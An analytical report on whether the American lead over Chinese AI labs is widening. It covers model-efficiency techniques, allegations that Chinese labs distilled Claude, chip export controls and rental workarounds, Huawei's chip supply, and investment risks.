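6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10^24 calculations

DeepSeek's V4 Pro uses about one thirty-third of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. This reduces the computation needed by less than a factor of 33, because a model that used all 1.6 trillion would have performed better, and DeepSeek could have matched V4 Pro with a smaller model of that kind.

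The design reduces computation but not memory use, since any expert might be needed for the next token. Moonshot recommends running K3 on linked groups of at least 64 AI chips.

Training such a model is also difficult. If the router keeps choosing the same experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a method that sets each expert's share of the work directly from the spread of the router's scores. K3's experts also work on a compressed version of each token's data, which reduces the traffic between chips. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, working on compressed data made the numbers inside the model grow out of control, and Moonshot fixed this by rescaling them and changing the function that each expert applies.

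DeepSeek had a similar difficulty with hyper-connections, a ByteDance idea for widening the channel that carries data from layer to layer. Training often became unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers. DeepSeek solved this by requiring that the table of numbers that mixes the data at each layer have no negative entries and that every row and column add up to one. A layer can then redistribute a signal without amplifying it.

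Moonshot claims that K3's design, along with better training methods and data, made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computing power into ability. Outsiders can't check that figure from the weights. The figure also includes gains from data, so if some of the data came from American models, part of the improvement came from distillation rather than engineering.

### Cheaper attention and coarser numbers

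Models use attention to relate each token in a text to the earlier ones. In standard attention, the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. A text of a million tokens contains about 500 billion pairs of tokens to compare. The model also has to store data on every earlier token in a KV cache.

V4 compresses its cache in two ways. One merges each short run of neighbouring entries into a single entry, then consults only the merged entries that look most relevant. The other merges much longer runs but consults all the results. A small window of recent tokens stays uncompressed to preserve their details. With a million tokens of context, V4 Pro needs 27% of the calculations per token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needed.

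DeepSeek went further in September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with two halves. Most of a user's prompt can skip the bulk of the work in the second half, so the model uses half as many parameters to process the prompt as to generate a response. Several layers also share one cache instead of each keeping its own.

Moonshot used a different method, Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of a growing cache. K3 combines it with a more conventional kind of attention. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes a second change that lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers, whereas a standard model adds them all up equally.

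Both labs also store many of their models' parameters as 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Rounding this coarsely normally damages a finished model, so the labs simulate the rounding during the later stages of training so that the model adjusts to it. For now, this mostly saves memory. DeepSeek concedes that current chips run its 4-bit calculations no faster than 8-bit ones, though the 4-bit calculations might be a third more efficient on future chips.

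Chip shortages probably encouraged this kind of work. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese research shifted towards compression, more efficient ways of running models and similar topics after the American export controls of October 2022. This is only a correlation, and the release of ChatGPT a month later could also explain the shift, but labs short of chips have an obvious reason to study efficiency.

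### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

All these techniques make models cheaper, but the big gain in ability came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. DeepSeek trained R1 with its own version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and still uses it.

The model writes a group of answers to one problem, say 16. A program checks each against the known solution and gives it a reward *r* of 1 or 0. GRPO then scores answer *i* against the rest of its group:

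*A*(*i*) = (*r*(*i*) − mean of *r*) / standard deviation of *r*

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. Older methods needed a second large model to estimate how well an attempt was going, but GRPO uses the group average instead. When all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group, so a lab needs a large supply of problems at the right level of difficulty.

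DeepSeek tested how well a model could learn to reason without worked examples. It took its base model, V3, and rewarded it for correct answers in a required format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from about 16% to over 70% on an American mathematics contest during training. OpenAI had shown users only summaries of its own model's reasoning, so DeepSeek couldn't simply have copied the full text. R1-Zero is the best single piece of evidence that a Chinese lab could reproduce an American advance by itself, although OpenAI had already shown that the goal was achievable.

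V4's training is more elaborate. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work, using worked examples and then GRPO for each. It then merges them into a single model, which writes its own answers and learns to match the relevant specialist's choice at each token.

### What a quoted training cost leaves out

V3, the base for R1, reportedly cost $5.6 million (SiliconANGLE, 2025), but that figure covers only one training run. It is therefore misleading to compare it, as SiliconANGLE does, with the hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars that OpenAI and Anthropic spend to develop and train their frontier models.

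DeepSeek calculated the V3 figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It stated at the time that this excluded earlier research and trial runs. The figure also leaves out:

- salaries, failed experiments and the cost of collecting data
- the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later priced at $294,000
- the purchase of the chips (DeepSeek used 2,048 of them, which would cost about $60 million at an assumed $30,000 each)
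- the cost of running the model for customers

If a lab trains on another company's outputs, its costs also leave out what that company spent making its model good enough to learn from.

The number is credible, though. V3's published size and the amount of text it was trained on imply about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, which is plausible for that much chip time. The same method gives about three times as many for V4 Pro, so its main training run would have cost around $16 million at V3's price per calculation. That would be remarkably cheap for a model eight months behind the frontier, but it is a poor guide to DeepSeek's total spending and doesn't show that an American lab would have paid much more for the same run.

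### What distillation can transfer

A strong model's answers can teach a weaker one how to break a task into steps, when to use a tool, or how to lay out a good report. The strong model can also write practice problems or grade the weaker model's attempts for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude for grading and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind Claude's answers.

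Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that distillation mainly supplies training data and is only one part of a longer process. It can't transfer the model itself, so a lab still has to get the weights, the chips and the know-how for running a huge training job from somewhere else. Claude's answers don't explain how to compress a KV cache or balance 896 experts.

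Distilling a closed model through paid access also gives a company less information than distilling its own models. When DeepSeek merges its specialists, it can train the student on the probability that a specialist assigns to every possible next token, whereas a paying customer normally sees only the token the model generated.

### The allegations and the replies

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale, in breach of its terms. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a letter to members of a House committee on China (Defense One, 2026). In June Anthropic also accused Alibaba, in a letter to two senators. Anthropic described Alibaba's alleged campaign as the largest known attack of its kind on the company, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

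| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to it | Period or date of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Disclosed in February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Disclosed in February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Disclosed in February 2026 |

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report by the Washington think tank SCSP, puts the total at 44.8 million at least. SCSP says the counts are allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its February attributions, which rest on technical records of the requests and in some cases on what other companies observed.

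On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns (Newsday). He argued that distillation lets foreign companies release products that seem to perform comparably "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost (ASIS International). The memorandum named no company, but in July Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

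In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory on distillation. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that it named six companies, the four Anthropic had named plus StepFun and Z.ai, and described distillation as the core of their strategy. CyberScoop lists xAI's Grok 4 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1, but Grok 4 came out six months after R1, so the agencies must have meant later versions.

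The companies have said little about the accusations. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded by the time TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. In 2025, DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the accusation by telling referees for the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model had probably been trained on some AI-written text from the web.

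Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, gave the most direct reply about K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes his sarcastic post that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. The timing rules out Fable 5 as a source for most of K3's training. But Fable 5 had also been available for a few days in June, before the government forced Anthropic to withdraw it, and fine-tuning on another model's answers can take only days. Moonshot could also have learned from older Claude models, which are the ones in Anthropic's February complaint.

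Beijing rejected the accusation and insisted that Chinese AI had advanced independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the memorandum as a new round of technology controls that reveals American unease. Several outside experts quoted by Shen objected to the word "theft", since nobody holds copyright in a model's output. That legal objection is reasonable, but it doesn't address whether distillation made K3 better.

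### How much difference distillation made

Anthropic claims that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with these labs and supports export controls, which might be discredited if the labs had progressed without those capabilities. Toner told the Senate that the evidence of distillation was strong but that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese labs could follow so closely. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese labs have made real engineering gains and that benchmark data alone cannot separate home-grown progress from distillation.

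The amount of data suggests where copying could matter. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, all 44.8 million come to about 90 billion tokens, while V4 Pro's initial training used 33 trillion, roughly 370 times as many. That is far too little to replace a base model's training text. But the later stages of training need much less. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, so the 3.4 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot would be a substantial addition. (An agent may need fifty exchanges to finish one task, in which case 3.4 million is only 68,000 tasks.)

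By Anthropic's counts, the Chinese labs that distilled most did not gain most, which suggests that distillation was not the main cause of their progress. Anthropic attributes 87 times as many exchanges with Claude to MiniMax as to DeepSeek, yet the two labs' best models tied on the Artificial Analysis index in June. Alibaba's count is more than eight times Moonshot's, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored slightly above Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max on Epoch AI's index. This is a weak test, since Anthropic can count only exchanges with Claude, and only those it detects.

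The timing also weakens the claim that copying closed the gap. According to SCSP's approximate readings of an Epoch AI chart, the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025. The agencies say the alleged campaigns began no later than late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before the period they describe. The lead then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while the campaigns were allegedly under way. However, smaller-scale distillation could have started earlier, and the lead might have grown more without distillation.

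Kimi K3 provides the most suggestive evidence that Chinese labs trained on the outputs of American models. Chris McGuire points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and writes like Fable 5. The web now contains many conversations with Claude, which could explain some of this but probably not all. Anthropic's account of MiniMax is harder to dismiss. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during the alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within a day. If so, MiniMax clearly thought the data was valuable.

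The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats K3's weakness at hacking as evidence that it was trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about hacking, so a model trained on those answers should be weak at it. But K3 was also far behind in research-level mathematics, which Anthropic has no reason to block. Moonshot may have given both subjects less attention than coding and office work.

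K3's benchmark results rule out the idea that it is merely a copy of Claude, because a model trained only to imitate should rarely beat its teacher. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, which was among the best Claude models on sale for most of the weeks before K3's launch, on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. On a few, it beat every American model that Moonshot listed. It scored 42 on SWE Marathon, a test of long software projects, compared with 40 for Opus 4.8, 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 35 for Fable 5. On BrowseComp, which tests searching the web for obscure facts, it led GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.8 points and Fable 5 by 3.2. These leads are mostly small, and Moonshot chose the tests. Moonshot could still have used distillation, because a lab can combine several teachers (the September advisory alleges 18 for Moonshot) and then improve on them with reinforcement learning.

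Cutting off Chinese labs' access to American models would be the most informative test of whether they need it, but no one has managed it. Anthropic announced better detection and stricter checks on new accounts in February, yet it says the largest campaign began two months later. A House committee had already found that Chinese companies kept their access after American labs tightened controls in response to DeepSeek. K3 then came out about four and a half months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's scale, a shorter lag than average. Chinese labs therefore showed no sign of suffering, but they apparently still had access, so this doesn't show that they could do without it. Even a successful crackdown would be hard to interpret if it coincided with tighter limits on chips.

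The evidence suggests that distillation played a limited role. It probably saved Chinese labs weeks or a few months of work in the later stages of training, mainly on coding and agent tasks. It can't explain the base models or the techniques that make them affordable. If this is right, a complete cut-off would lengthen the lag somewhat but wouldn't return Chinese labs to where they were in 2023. A lab could measure the effect properly by training the same base model twice, with and without data from American models, but no Chinese lab has an incentive to publish the result.

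### Chinese methods in American hands

Ideas have also moved from China to America, mostly in the open. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone use its outputs to train other models, whereas Anthropic forbids its competitors to train models on Claude's outputs. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 retrained to answer questions censored in China. The same month, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle used DeepSeek's GRPO training method to improve its open model Tülu.

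Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers referred to Chinese open-weight models in their papers at broadly similar rates. Researchers at American companies used them too, with only a modest preference for American models. American patents often mentioned ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's Llama but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies avoid naming Chinese models in patents out of legal and political caution, and that patents therefore understate how much American companies rely on them. Another possible explanation is that companies experiment with Chinese models but build their products on American ones.

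Some techniques have passed between the US and China more than once. In 2024, the American researcher Keller Jordan and his collaborators published Muon, a faster method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Moonshot worked out how to use it on large models and published the results, and DeepSeek then adopted it for V4. Moonshot has also contributed code for K3's new kind of attention to vLLM, free software that developers in both countries use to run models.

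This exchange limits the advantage Chinese labs get from their own engineering. When DeepSeek publishes a new way to shrink the KV cache, American labs can read about it the same day, and they have more chips to use it on. OpenAI and Anthropic reveal much less about how they build their best models, so outsiders can't tell how many Chinese techniques those models already use.

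## Whether greater computing power will widen the American lead

The main argument for a growing American lead is that published techniques pass easily between the two countries but data centres don't. American companies raise far more money than Chinese ones, which lets them buy more chips, and a lab with more chips can train larger models and improve them faster.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in computing power at about 9 to 1 and expects it to matter more as AI improves. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once and more copies of its own models, which now do part of the research. Better models then speed up work on their successors, so a small lead could compound.

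The evidence so far doesn't fit this argument well. The United States has had several times more computing power than China for years, yet Chinese models' lag has stayed at around six and a half months since late 2024. Either the advantage needs more time to take effect, or Chinese labs have found ways around it, some of which may now be getting harder to use.

### How many chips each country has

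Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents. They divide the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the example of a Google chip that performs 2.3 times as many calculations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure ignores memory and software, so it probably overstates how capable Chinese chips are.

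According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly 7.2 to 1. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and about 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad. Multiplying the 3.6 million that are not rented abroad by 7.2 suggests an American stock of about 26 million, though this figure is rough because the two sources use different methods.

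Other estimates for China are lower. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million by adding up the computing power Chinese AI companies need to run their services and train their models. A colleague had reached 2.7 million the day before by counting chips. The analyst who made the later estimate already knew the earlier figure, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if the estimates were independent.

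Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that pace, a sevenfold gap in computing power puts Chinese labs a little over two years behind, yet their models are only about half a year behind. Efficient engineering, copying and published research presumably explain why the gap in models is smaller.

New production is even more lopsided than the existing stock. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output amounts to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. American production also includes Google's chips, whose supplier, Broadcom, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter alone.

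### Horinger and Colossus 2

The gap is similar between the largest individual sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from satellite photographs. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so the number and size of a building's cooling units indicate how much power its computers can use. Blurred fan blades and water vapour indicate that the building is operating. The estimate excludes one zone of the campus because its buildings had too little cooling for AI work.

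They then used Huawei's past sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that there were about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world.

Horinger isn't quite China's largest site. According to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), another site in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, has 123,000 H100-equivalents, or about 11% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI projects that it will have 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027. But Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, the record will be about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by August 2027, and the Chinese site will have 14% of that, so China would barely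 be catching up despite building very quickly.

### How the export controls work

The American controls on chipmaking equipment and components work because few companies make these things. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this with an index that squares each supplier's percentage share of a market and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American regulators consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000. Advanced packaging, which joins a chip's parts together, scores 8,100 because one company does close to 90% of it. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, scores 4,174, with three companies supplying nearly all of it. (China has similar power over some raw materials. Production of gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, scores close to 9,800.)

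Sales of finished chips to China require a licence, but this control has been circumvented in several ways. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's computing power at the time. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records offer some support, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

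Washington also opened a legal route in January 2026, when it began to consider applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggesting that Nvidia had not yet sold any.

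Chinese labs' most important way around American chip controls was to rent American chips in data centres outside China, which American rules still generally permitted in April 2026, as Epoch AI explains. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* quotes Chinese practitioners who described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind, and it concludes that training frontier models still relies largely on recent Nvidia hardware accessed through offshore partners.

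Kimi K3 made this arrangement a political problem. The White House said that Moonshot had trained the model on restricted chips in Thailand. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that by August an American agency was studying how Chinese companies rent the chips they can't buy. If the White House is right, Kimi K3, the Chinese model that came closest to the frontier in 2026, is weak evidence that Chinese labs can manage without American chips.

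### The November rule

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* adds that the rule introduces licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, most of them in Southeast Asia. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Four days later, the Commerce Department added seven firms to its trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

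Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all overseas access to chips. That forecast comes from unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If it is right, the lag would grow even if the quality of Moonshot's new models did not suffer. A lab's latest major model is three months old on average if the lab releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every twelve. Moonshot alone would therefore fall three months further behind on average, although other labs' releases would fill some of the gap if those labs kept their own access to chips.

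It is unclear how strictly Washington will enforce the rule. Press reports summarised by Rhodium Group suggest that the department had delayed the Megaspeed listing for months. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected China's rented computing power to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, out of a total of 8.8 million. Losing all the rented power would remove just under a third of that total, but probably a much larger share of what labs use for frontier training.

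### Training runs and experiments

A lab can train a frontier model without the world's largest data centre. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 calculations.

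Horinger could do that. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the site a peak of 1.6 × 10^20 calculations a second. If a training run achieved a fifth of that peak, 10^26 calculations would take

10^26 / (0.2 × 1.6 × 10^20) = 3.1 million seconds, or 36 days

Using 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones would roughly double the training time. In practice, Huawei would struggle to keep so many chips working together for weeks, and it has other uses for them. But the amount of computing in one training run isn't what keeps Chinese models behind.

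Kaplan's observation is the best evidence against the simple argument that the biggest data centre produces the best model. It is weaker evidence against the argument that more computing power helps by allowing more experiments. Labs find better algorithms by trying many ideas on real chips, and Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares chips to production lines. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many or experiment much with new ones.

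Moonshot's experience after launching K3 fits RAND's comparison. The company could not meet demand and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers. K3 also generated only 33 tokens a second, less than half the speed of Claude Fable 5. However, K3's weights are public, so other companies can run it on their own chips, and Moonshot's shortage of computing power limits its revenue more than it limits the use of K3. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread this way.

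### Whether AI-assisted research makes a lead compound

The strongest evidence for a compounding lead comes from METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate in detail.

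A doubling would have large effects if Chinese labs didn't share in it. On Epoch AI's capability index, the American frontier was rising by 14 points a year, and the best Chinese model was about 5 points behind in September. Suppose American progress doubled to 28 points a year while Chinese progress stayed at 14:

- After a year the gap would be 5 + 28 − 14 = 19 points.
- At their own pace, Chinese labs would need 19/14 of a year, or 16 months, to reach the level American models had attained by then.
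- By the usual backward-looking measure, the lag would be only 19/28 of a year, or 8 months.

The usual measure would therefore make a serious widening look fairly mild.

Chinese labs kept up, though, when reasoning models sped up American progress in 2024, adopting the same method within a few months. They can also use AI in their own research, including models nearly as good as those American companies sell.

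Chinese labs may find it harder to keep up this time. Anyone who used a reasoning model could see its method, but customers can't see how Anthropic's models speed up work inside the company. And if AI systems do more of the research, the number of researchers a lab has will depend on how many chips it can spare. Nobody knows how strongly the pace of research depends on computing power. If it rises with the square root, nine times the chips would triple the pace, but if it rises with the tenth root, they would increase it by only 25%.

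### What Huawei can and can't supply

Some people doubt that the gap will widen because China is replacing the chips it can't buy. DeepSeek reported in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for V4.1-Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Using Huawei chips for this traffic frees Nvidia chips for training.

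Answering requests suits Huawei's chips better than training does. Generating text requires a chip to read the model's parameters from memory again and again, so the speed of its memory often matters more than its speed at arithmetic. Epoch AI compares the 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory, to Nvidia's B300:

| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
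| Peak 4-bit calculations per second | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion | 6.75 times |
| Memory speed | 4 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second | 2 times |
| Assumed price | $20,000 | $40,000 | |
| Calculations per dollar | | | 3.4 times |
| Memory speed per dollar | | | None |

The number of chips is a bigger problem than their quality. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia and does not currently plan to train models on them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei can make about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so DeepSeek alone would take about half of the year's production. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because demand at home was so strong.

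High-bandwidth memory is what limits production. Nearly 30% of Huawei's 2026 output depends on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out this year. Chinese memory production is growing fast, but from a very low level. In 2028 Nvidia should still have 11 times as much usable memory and get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Using only Chinese memory, Huawei would then produce about

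1 / (11 × 9) = 1%

as much computing power as Nvidia. This forecast could prove too low if Chinese memory makers beat their targets. Huawei has surprised people on timing. It now expects to release the Ascend 960DT, which it designed for training, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

Chips are scarcer than electricity in China. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how the country's huge expansion of power supply could help it narrow the gap. In theory, the 540 gigawatts of capacity that China added in 2025 could supply the computers at more than 3,000 sites like Horinger. Cheap power makes Huawei's less efficient chips affordable to run, but it doesn't solve the chip shortage. China's advantage in power would matter more if American companies had chips but lacked the electricity to run them.

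### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for multinational companies, argues that denying China American chips accelerates its own industry. Graylin also argues that the controls failed to keep American models far ahead, since the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening them. That estimate of the current gap is low, as outside testers found six to eight months. Smuggling and overseas rental of chips also kept the controls from being fully effective, so this period is weak evidence of what strict controls would do.

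Rhodium Group's scenarios help show how much depends on this dispute. The table gives the computing power installed in the United States in 2030 as a multiple of what Chinese companies could use.

| American policy | Chinese chip production disappoints | Chinese chip production succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A deal that lets Chinese companies rent from big American cloud providers | 5 times | 3 times |
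| Strict enforcement against smuggling, rental and H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

If American policy doesn't affect Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves the United States with a bigger advantage in either column. But if Graylin is right that strict controls are what make Chinese production succeed, the choice is between the bottom-right and top-left cells, which are both 5. In that case the controls would make no difference to the American advantage in 2030, although they would still widen it before then. Rhodium Group puts the gap in 2027 at 12 to 1 with strict enforcement, compared with 7 to 1 under a deal.

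Beijing has been trying to replace American chips since long before the latest rules, and it has discouraged companies from buying even the ones Washington allows. Looser controls would therefore be unlikely to slow Chinese chipmaking much. In every cell, the United States also keeps at least three times as much computing power as China.

### Whether investors will keep paying

The American advantage in chips depends on investors who expect to earn their money back, and a good Chinese model might weaken that expectation. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared how share prices moved when DeepSeek released R1 and when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Taboga measured the change from the closing price on the first day of each reaction to the closing price on the last.

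| | DeepSeek R1 (24 to 27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15 to 17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | Not listed | −35.1% |

The market as a whole fell by almost the same amount each time, but different companies suffered. Taboga attributes the difference to cost. R1 was more than 25 times cheaper to use than OpenAI's o1-preview, which suggested that good models might need much less computing and the world fewer chips. K3 was priced like a frontier model. Running the Artificial Analysis tests on it cost $2,437, only 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol. It was therefore mainly a threat to other labs with little to sell besides a model.

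Taboga warns that these figures don't measure the models' effects. During the July window, chip shares also fell more widely and the war between the United States and Iran re-escalated. A standard event study would at least subtract the movement expected from the market as a whole. If Nvidia's shares normally move twice as much as the S&P 500, the market accounts for 3 percentage points of each fall. That leaves 14 points in January 2025 and 1.6 points in July 2026. The July remainder is well within an ordinary week's movement for Nvidia.

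Investors seem to have feared cheap AI more than Chinese AI, and that fear faded. Demand for AI chips didn't decline in the eighteen months after R1, because lower prices led people to use more AI. Another strong Chinese model is therefore unlikely to stop American investment by itself.

Debt is a more plausible threat. In late November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion in bonds in 2026, about two-fifths of what the four biggest spenders expect to invest that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". When labs and cloud companies depend on each other's money, as Anthropic and Amazon do, financial trouble at one can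 spread quickly to its suppliers and lenders.

A financial crisis would slow the growth of American computing power but wouldn't remove the chips already installed. If American companies bought no AI chips for a year while China's computing power grew from 4.6 to 8.8 million H100-equivalents, as the Institute for Progress forecast, a sevenfold American advantage would shrink to a little under fourfold. China would also have trouble growing that fast, because American-designed chips make up about 65% of its expected total in 2027. Chinese labs are also vulnerable to a loss of investor confidence. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have less income to fall back on if investors withdraw.

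### Signs to watch in 2027 and 2028

Several events with approximate dates will provide evidence on whether the lead is widening.

- **January to July 2027.** Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. If Moonshot releases its successor around January, losing overseas chips hasn't slowed the company much. If nothing has appeared by July, its reported forecast was about right.
- **February 2027.** The big American cloud companies usually announce their spending plans for the year with their winter results. Cuts below 2026 levels would be the first clear sign that investors are losing patience.
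- **By the end of March 2027.** Huawei is due to release the Ascend 960DT. The release matters less than whether a leading Chinese lab then trains its best model on it.
- **September 2027.** On Epoch AI's index, a gap of more than about 10 points between the best American and Chinese models, double the gap of a year earlier, would indicate that the lead is compounding. A gap still near 5 would count against it.
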